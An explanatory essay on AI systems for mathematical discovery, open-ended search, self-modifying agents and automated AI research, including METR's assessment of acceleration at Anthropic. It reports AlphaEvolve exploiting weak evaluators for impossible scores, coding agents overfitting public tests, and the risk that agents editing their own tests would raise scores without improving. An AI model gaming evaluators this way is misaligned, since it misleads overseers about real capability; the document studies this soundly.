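Ordinary genetic algorithms change programs at random, and most random changes break them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch has a language model write the changes, so the new versions are usually valid code. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes using FunSearch to look for large cap sets, which are the collections in Gowers's example of grid points with no three in a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, and lines can leave it at one edge and re-enter at the opposite edge. In eight dimensions the grid has $3^8$, or 6,561, points, and there are far too many possible collections to check.

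The researchers wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that sets the priorities. If this function puts all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1 first, for example, the program collects those 256 points and then gets stuck, because every other point completes a line. The search for a better function works like this:

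1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It shows them to the language model as versions 0 and 1, with the better one last, and the model writes version 2.
3. An evaluator runs the new function and measures the size of the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid results.
4. The remaining functions go into the database with their scores.

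The database holds several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each cleared island from the best function on a surviving one. This keeps one early success from dominating the whole search.

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. It did so in only 4 of 140 runs, and the paper's results typically took about a million samples from the language model.

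Selection makes such a search feasible because it can keep partial progress. Suppose a better function requires five changes, and the model makes each one in 1% of its attempts. It would make all five together in about one of every ten billion attempts. But if each change raises the score a little, selection can keep it, and finding all five takes about 500 attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore recommend the method for problems with a fast evaluator and a graded score. They consider theorem proving unsuitable because a proof attempt usually just passes or fails.

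The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he points out that nobody told the model which problem it was working on. The model received two versions of a short function and wrote a similar one, millions of times. This is a good argument against crediting the model with mathematical insight, but it also shows that a process can make a discovery even if its language model contributes only plausible variations.

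People contributed to the best results too. One of the mathematicians noticed that a function FunSearch had found for a related problem relied on a previously unknown symmetry, and the team then restricted the search to symmetric solutions. The size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions grows roughly like $C^n$, and FunSearch's first result raised the lower bound on $C$ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The symmetric search raised it to 2.2202, though the best upper bound is still 2.756.

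### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. It also uses stronger models and gives them more information about the problem, so it needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications, but Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for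 such methods by numerical optimisation. The successful version of the program took 15 rounds of changes.

The reduction of one multiplication in 49 grows when one applies the method to blocks within blocks. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the method reduces the number of multiplications from about 282 million to 255 million. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that the work grows as about $N^{2.792}$ for matrices with $N$ rows, compared with $N^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. In September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gave a version with 204 other operations, such as additions, but did not measure whether it runs faster on a computer.

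### Dozens of problems, hints and loopholes

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that his team, often working outside their own fields, got comparable results in a day or two.

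Small hints from the researchers greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asks for the smallest set of a certain kind in a grid of $q$ by $q$ points. On its own, AlphaEvolve found a set that left out roughly $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that one could leave out about $q^{3/2}$, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. If $q$ is about 10,000, this increases the number of points left out from roughly 92,000 to a million, ignoring constant factors. On another problem, AlphaEvolve made no progress until the researchers showed it code for a standard construction, and then it beat the record.

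AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. In the first problem the team tried, the evaluator estimated an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve found highly irregular functions that made the estimate wrong and earned impossibly high scores. In a simpler case, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A function that dips below zero only between those points would pass. The researchers say they would now restrict the search to step functions, which an evaluator can measure more reliably.

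Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights. Gowers takes a similar view of the later results from OpenAI's models, which used a different method.

Setting up one of these problems took a few hours on average, but most of them came from the literature and already had a clear quantity to improve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts whose work was closer to deciding what the question should be, and who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

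### What the search actually changes

A search can raise its score by finding a new idea or by finding better settings for an old one, and the score doesn't show which. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds per run. Typically, a few jumps produced most of the gain, and the score stayed flat between them. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

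The most common change was to adjust numbers in the code, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score. The researchers also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. Much of the later evolution was therefore tuning that a simpler method could have done.

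Two of the four systems also overfitted on at least 30% of the programming problems the researchers checked, raising their scores on the public tests but not on hidden ones. These results show why a record score alone is weak evidence of an original idea. The runs were short and mostly used smaller or cheaper models, so longer runs with the best models might contain more new structure.

### Why the search stops

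An evolutionary search has nothing left to select for once it reaches its goal. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping. The previous record was 592. The evaluator added up the overlaps, so a perfect arrangement scored zero. Once AlphaEvolve had reduced the total to practically zero, no other arrangement could score noticeably better. For the search to continue, someone had to ask for 594 spheres.

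A program can automate that step by raising the number after every success. But the system would keep packing spheres and never move on to prime numbers. The search can also get stuck before it reaches the goal if every small change makes the current best program worse. Biological evolution seems different because it has kept producing new forms for billions of years without a fixed target. Each new species can create opportunities for others, as trees did for giraffes and caterpillars.

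### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers do not agree on what makes a process open-ended, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on how well an observer can predict what comes next. Suppose a system produces a sequence of items, such as pictures, programs or scientific papers. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. To count as open-ended, the system must meet two conditions.

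Novelty means that, however much the observer has seen, there is always a later item that is harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence makes any given later item easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Three simple sequences illustrate this. The first alternates between A and B forever. The second is a series of fair coin tosses, each of which takes one bit to predict. The third is a chain of theorems in which each builds on the one before. If a student who has read the first $t$ theorems needs one bit of help for every missing step, then $\ell(t,T) = T - t$.

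| Sequence | Error on item 10 after 5 items | Error on item 20 after 5 items | Error on item 20 after 15 items | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Chain of theorems | 5 | 15 | 5 | Yes |

The alternating pattern soon becomes predictable. Coin tosses stay surprising but never become more so, and past tosses don't help to predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching from one kind of random noise to another, unrelated kind. This can keep surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable because earlier kinds of noise don't help to predict later ones.

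Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo's successive versions were open-ended for expert players, who could learn from them and still lose to the next version. The same versions would not surprise someone who already knew perfect play, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Human memory also sets a limit, because a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can't use the concept to understand a later article on calculus.

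Hughes and colleagues argue that, by this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually learns the whole distribution. They add that the argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model on new data, or if the model can combine ideas using its context and an outside check.

The definition admits some sequences that nobody would call a series of discoveries. One is a list in which each item repeats all earlier coin tosses and adds one more: H, then HT, then HTT. After $t$ items the observer knows $t$ tosses, so predicting item $T$ takes $T - t$ more bits, exactly as in the chain of theorems. The list therefore meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features of an item count towards the error, and a sensible observer could ignore the tosses. But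 the difficult question of what is worth learning then becomes part of choosing the error.

### Interest as progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a measure that closes this loophole. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data is interesting while an observer is learning to compress it better. If $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ are the number of bits the observer needs to store the same history $h$ before and after learning something, then the interest is

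$$C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber calls it a discovery when finding a pattern in data produces an unusually large reduction in the bits needed to store it. For example, storing the first 1,000 numbers of the sequence 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 separately takes roughly 16,000 bits. Someone who notices that the gaps are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on can replace the list with a program of a few hundred bits, saving more than 15,000 bits. The sequence is then boring, because there is nothing left to save.

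The growing list of coin tosses scores almost nothing on this measure. An observer makes a little progress by noticing that each item repeats the one before it, but each new toss always takes one bit to record. A series of theorems can remain interesting if later results simplify earlier ones.

*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) turned a similar idea into a working reward. Ren took a small network that could redraw handwritten digits, trained it for a few steps on a new picture, and based the reward on how much its error fell. Korean and Greek characters scored well because they were unfamiliar but quick to learn. The network started with similar errors on digits mixed with noise but improved much less, and pure noise received almost no reward. An image generator trained on digits and guided by this reward drew coherent new signs made of pen-like strokes. Rewarding pictures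 only for being unlike known digits gave shapeless results.

However, scoring pictures only by how much the error fell rated noisy pictures too highly, so Ren had to limit how large the error could be before and after learning. With these limits, someone still had to decide how unfamiliar a good picture should be.

### What an open-ended system needs

A definition doesn't say how to build such a system. The experiments so far suggest four requirements:

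- An unlimited source of tasks. If there are only a fixed number of tasks, the system eventually runs out.
- A judge of what is interesting. A robot could learn to fetch one stone, then two, then three, and never get to anything else.
- An archive of stepping stones, meaning earlier results that may turn out to be useful for something else.
- Learning that keeps earlier skills. Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before, so it may lose the skills that later tasks need.

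Useful intermediate results, or stepping stones, often don't look like the final result. On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. Someone who had set out to breed a car would probably have discarded the face.

### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Stanley drew a radical conclusion from such cases and removed the goal altogether. In their novelty search, a program scores well if its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, whether or not it gets closer to solving the task. The score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current programs and an archive of earlier ones:

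$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. With $k = 2$, a robot that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5, and one that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5.

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new, on simulated robots in a difficult maze. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40, because most of the searches got stuck in dead ends near the exit. Novelty search did well partly because the maze was small, its walls left few ways to behave differently, and the researchers counted only a robot's final position as its behaviour. In a larger world, most new behaviour would be useless, and novelty search does not distinguish it from behaviour worth pursuing.

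*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) argues that most systems for generating research ideas still assume a fixed objective, although scientists' goals change as evidence comes in.

### POET

In novelty search, a person still has to supply the maze. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to create tasks while other programs learned to solve them. Each task was an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker. POET made small random changes to existing courses and kept new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course had its own walker, and POET regularly tested whether a walker from one course did better on another than that course's own walker.

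These transfers let walkers cross courses that direct training could not solve. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with one knee bent. A copy placed on a course with small stumps had to stand upright to get over them. When POET moved the copy back to the flat course, the copy walked faster than the original, although nobody had planned the stumps as a way to improve walking on flat ground.

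Having a separate walker for each course also avoids forgetting, but no single walker learns everything. The courses were limited too, varying only in a few features such as gaps, stumps and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced a more flexible way to describe courses and a measure of whether the system was still making progress. The measure counted the courses that were new, passed the difficulty test and were later solved by some walker. The original system's count grew more slowly as a long run went on, while the enhanced version's count kept rising until the run ended.

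### OMNI

POET selected courses mainly for difficulty and novelty, but a task can have the right difficulty and still be pointless. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The idea is that a model trained on human writing has learned something about what people find worthwhile, which nobody can write down as a formula. OMNI combines these judgements with a measure of whether the agent is still improving at a task. In simulated worlds with many repetitive tasks, its agents learned more than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by improvement alone.

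OMNI drew its tasks from a set that the researchers had prepared. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write each new task as computer code, including the simulated world and the test for success. In principle, this allows any task that a program can describe. The model's prompt for each new task includes a few related tasks from the archive. A check then compares the proposed task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.

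Neither system fully solves the problem of keeping skills in a single agent. Hughes and colleagues describe a partial solution, a Minecraft-playing agent called Voyager, which saves each working skill as code and reuses it. Its language model's weights never change, so new skills can't overwrite old ones. But the model itself doesn't learn, and the agent can only reuse skills it can write as code.

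### Whether novelty keeps growing

No experiment can prove that a process will go on forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Making the agent larger and giving it more tasks each helped it adapt to more new worlds, which suggests that its size and the number of tasks had both been limiting it. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every course the system can generate.

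More recent systems use language models as participants. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment, replacing the human users with models that can interpret images. It compared the models' pictures with those that people had bred, measuring how much of the range of appearances and meanings each collection covered and how evenly the family tree of pictures branched. These measures matched much of the researchers' judgment of which collections were better. The researchers say most of the experiments should have run longer, so the results don't show whether the models could match people.

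*TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents in a shared world without giving them a goal and studies what they do. It points out that researchers usually have to decide in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce novelty of a kind they did not expect. A score that levels off could therefore mean that the system has stopped producing new ideas, or that its new ideas no longer affect the score.

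### A judge trained on human text

OMNI's judge was trained on human writing, so a skeptic could argue that OMNI only moves the imitation from answering questions to choosing them. The judge might reject a promising task because nobody has written about anything like it. TerraLingua makes a related objection, that prompting a model to look for novelty builds in an agenda instead of letting novelty emerge. Different models also give similar answers, and a judge that shares the biases of the model proposing the tasks would be unlikely to correct them.

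One reply is that the judge chooses only what to try, while the simulator determines what happens. Whether a robot can cross a new course doesn't depend on what people have written about robots. The judge's verdicts also change as the archive grows, because tasks that were once new may become routine. People acquire their taste from earlier work too. *OMNI-EPIC* compares its procedure to the way researchers read a few papers, have an idea, check the literature and publish.

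This reply shows that a judge with human taste can lead to results nobody has seen before, but not that the taste itself can develop. A mathematician who learns a surprising new method may come to care about questions that seemed pointless before, while the preferences of a judge with fixed weights can change only because of what is in its prompt. Schmidhuber and Ren propose measuring progress in learning, which doesn't require knowing what people like. But Ren's network had also learned from human handwriting, and this affected which new signs it could learn quickly.

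The objection matters less when the task has an independent score. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol would have looked like a mistake to a judge that favoured human-like play, but the rules of Go determined the winner. With such a score, a conventional judge mostly slows the search, as long as it doesn't exclude unusual attempts completely. There is no comparable score for choosing which mathematical questions to ask, so a system would need a judge that keeps learning from the results of the system's choices.

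## Systems that modify themselves and automate AI research

The shallowest way for a system to modify itself is to change what its language model reads, as OMNI does when it updates its judge's prompt. A system can also rewrite the software around the model, retrain the model's weights or help build a replacement. These deeper changes can achieve more, but they cost more and take longer to test.

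### Notes and memory

A system with fixed weights can still learn if it saves text that it will read later. Suppose a coding assistant spends an hour finding out that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. If it writes this in a file, and the software adds the file to later prompts, the next session starts with the answer. Voyager similarly saves and reuses the code for its Minecraft skills.

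People can read, correct and delete such notes, which they can't do with facts stored in weights. But a thousand notes of 100 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, so the software has to pick the few that matter for each task. One wrong note can spoil every later session that uses it. And just as a page of chess advice won't make a weak player strong, a note helps only if the model can act on it.

People usually design the system that stores an agent's notes and supply the agent's tasks, and they often supply the feedback that shows whether a note was worth keeping. Some agents can also alter their own programs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a programming problem.

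### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent's program gives the language model its tools, shows it files and runs its commands. The program is ordinary code, so a model that can write code can rewrite it, but the hard part is knowing whether the new version is better.

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it will do in future. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such proofs are impossible in practice because the effect of a change depends on the model's training and on the task. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent in one setting but confuse it in another.

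Their Darwin Gödel Machine uses trials instead of proofs. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
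4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The preference for few offspring spreads the search. If the chance of selection is the score divided by the number of offspring, an agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has one child is three times as likely to be picked as an agent that solves 40% and has four.

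After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace specific lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These techniques were new to the system, but human engineers already used similar ones.

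Picking the best of 80 agents exaggerates the improvement, since some do well by luck. The best agent solved 38% of a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent solved about 14% of each, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model used in the search, the original program solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

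Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving agents, which is what self-improvement requires. The other version kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. In the full system, the series of changes that led to the best agent included two that lowered the score.

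The language model's weights never changed, so the search could only find better ways to use the model's existing abilities. People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for selecting parents and keeping the archive, and the system could not edit those rules. A later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Something still has to test whether the new procedure works better.

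### Retraining the weights

A model can also write the material for its own retraining, which *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls a self-edit. In the paper's method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes down what follows from it. For example, given "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1940", it might write that the bridge was open for eight years. A training program fine-tunes the model on these statements, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

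Reinforcement learning rewards the study notes ("self-edits") that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write better ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's notes worked better than those written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, a model with about a billion parameters chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It could, for instance, rotate or reflect the examples or change how strongly each one affected its weights. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the figures represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings.

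SEAL's reward depends on how well the model learns the current material, so it doesn't penalize forgetting older material. *STABLE* (2025) points out that successive self-edits can therefore overwrite what the model learned before. If each update erased 2% of what remained of an earlier lesson, only about 13% would be left after 100 updates, compared with about 90% if each update erased 0.1%.

STABLE adds a gate that checks each edit for forgetting, then rejects it or scales it down if the model forgets too much. The gate needs a good test of the old skills, and it must distinguish forgetting from correction. For example, a model that learns of a country's new president should stop naming the previous one as the current president.

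Continual learning is researchers' term for lasting learning from a stream of new material. In 2026, developers still add lasting knowledge to commercial models mainly by training and releasing new versions, which they can test on many skills before replacing the old ones. What an assistant learns during one user's project lasts only if the software saves it or the developer includes it in later training. People supply the training procedure for new versions, as they did for SEAL, where they also supplied the passages, the questions and the correct answers.

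### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and use it to help build its successor. The most detailed evidence on how much this helps comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models.

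METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear measure of success) about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

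Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

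Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so the public evidence is stronger for the acceleration than for its cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

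Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

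A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. A warning is more useful before the effect is obvious, but the filing is not independent evidence that the effect has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

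### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Much of the work of building a model is deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The tested model designs experiments and describes them in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The tested model then interprets the results and proposes the next experiment.

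Each of the eight tasks is a piece of AI research work, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn created the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that no model can have seen the answers. The limit is 40 hours of processor time within a total of 120 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

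The main measure is how much processor time a model needs to reach a given score. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

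This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025 among the leading models. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can grow faster than final scores because later improvements usually take longer to find. If every doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to the score, a model that stays 0.1 ahead of the expert needs only half as much time to reach any given score.

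The same coding agent implemented every model's experiments, so the scores don't show how well a model writes and debugs its own. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this mattered by having Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and code them. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts', almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved with a separate coding agent. But the separate agent was also Opus 4.8, so the test is little evidence of how a model that chooses good experiments but codes badly would perform.

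TasteVal also supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Another benchmark, *rTaste* (2026), gives agents a research paper and lets them choose what to test.

The models achieved their efficiency with known kinds of method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final entries with the published literature. None contained a major component missing from the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The same was true of the human entries, of which 20% used known recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component. On these tasks, people and models both made progress mainly through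 what Boden calls combinational creativity.

### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

If AI doubles the speed of research, research won't necessarily keep accelerating. Later discoveries tend to take more work, so the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their speed is proportional to the efficiency of their software, meaning how much they can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies that efficiency by $m$. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the systems do it $m$ times as fast:

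$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling of effort}}{\text{time for the last one}} = \frac{2}{m}$$

Growth therefore accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. In the table, one year of research has already been done, and the first doubling takes another year. For simplicity, the speed stays constant within each round.

| Round | Work needed, in years at the original speed | Speed if m = 2.5 | Time taken | Speed if m = 1.6 | Time taken |
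|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.6 months | 1.6 | 15 months |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 | 7.7 months | 2.56 | 18.8 months |
| 4 | 8 | 15.6 | 6.1 months | 4.1 | 23.4 months |

With $m = 2.5$, efficiency reaches 39 times its starting level in about three years. With $m = 1.6$, it reaches about 6.6 times that level in nearly six years. Software keeps improving in the slower case, and each round brings the same proportional gain but takes longer than the last. In the faster case, infinitely many rounds would fit into 60 months, so physical limits or a lack of further improvements would have to slow it at some point.

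Limited computing power can make an accelerating process slow down. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra uses a simple formula in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays fixed, 2.5 times as much labour makes research only √2.5, or about 1.6, times as fast. Each round then takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before, even though $m$ is still 2.5. More efficient software might reduce the problem by letting researchers run experiments with less computing power.

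The same formula implies that Anthropic's researchers have become much more than twice as fast. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, that would take nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but people can misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

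Choosing better experiments can partly make up for limited computing power. On TasteVal's tasks, being 2.3 times as efficient has the same effect as running experiments on hardware 2.3 times as fast. Accurate predictions also help, because a researcher can skip an experiment whose result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction of an experiment's score.

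Slow experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only five times as fast. Any further speedup requires shorter or fewer experiments.

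Poor judgement can waste time and computing power. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could treat a chance result as an improvement. Epoch AI found a similar weakness. If a system can't identify which of its results matter, its generation-verification gap is small, and working faster only produces more weak results.

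The public evidence doesn't show whether automating AI research would lead to runaway progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that results from small experiments that can be scored quickly also apply to the largest training runs.

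### Who controls the process

A system can do much of the work of improving itself without being fully autonomous. One test of its autonomy is who sets the goal, supplies the evaluator, pays for the computing and can stop the process.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents proposed their own new features, but the researchers chose the goal, which was to do well on coding benchmarks. People also wrote the tests, paid for runs that lasted about two weeks, and confined the agents to isolated environments with strict time limits. If the agents had been able to edit the tests, they could have raised their scores without becoming better programmers, so independence from human evaluators would not guarantee improvement.

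Computing for frontier research is far more expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments and earned $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's main product is access to Claude, so revenue from current models helps pay for their successors, though people still decide how to spend it.

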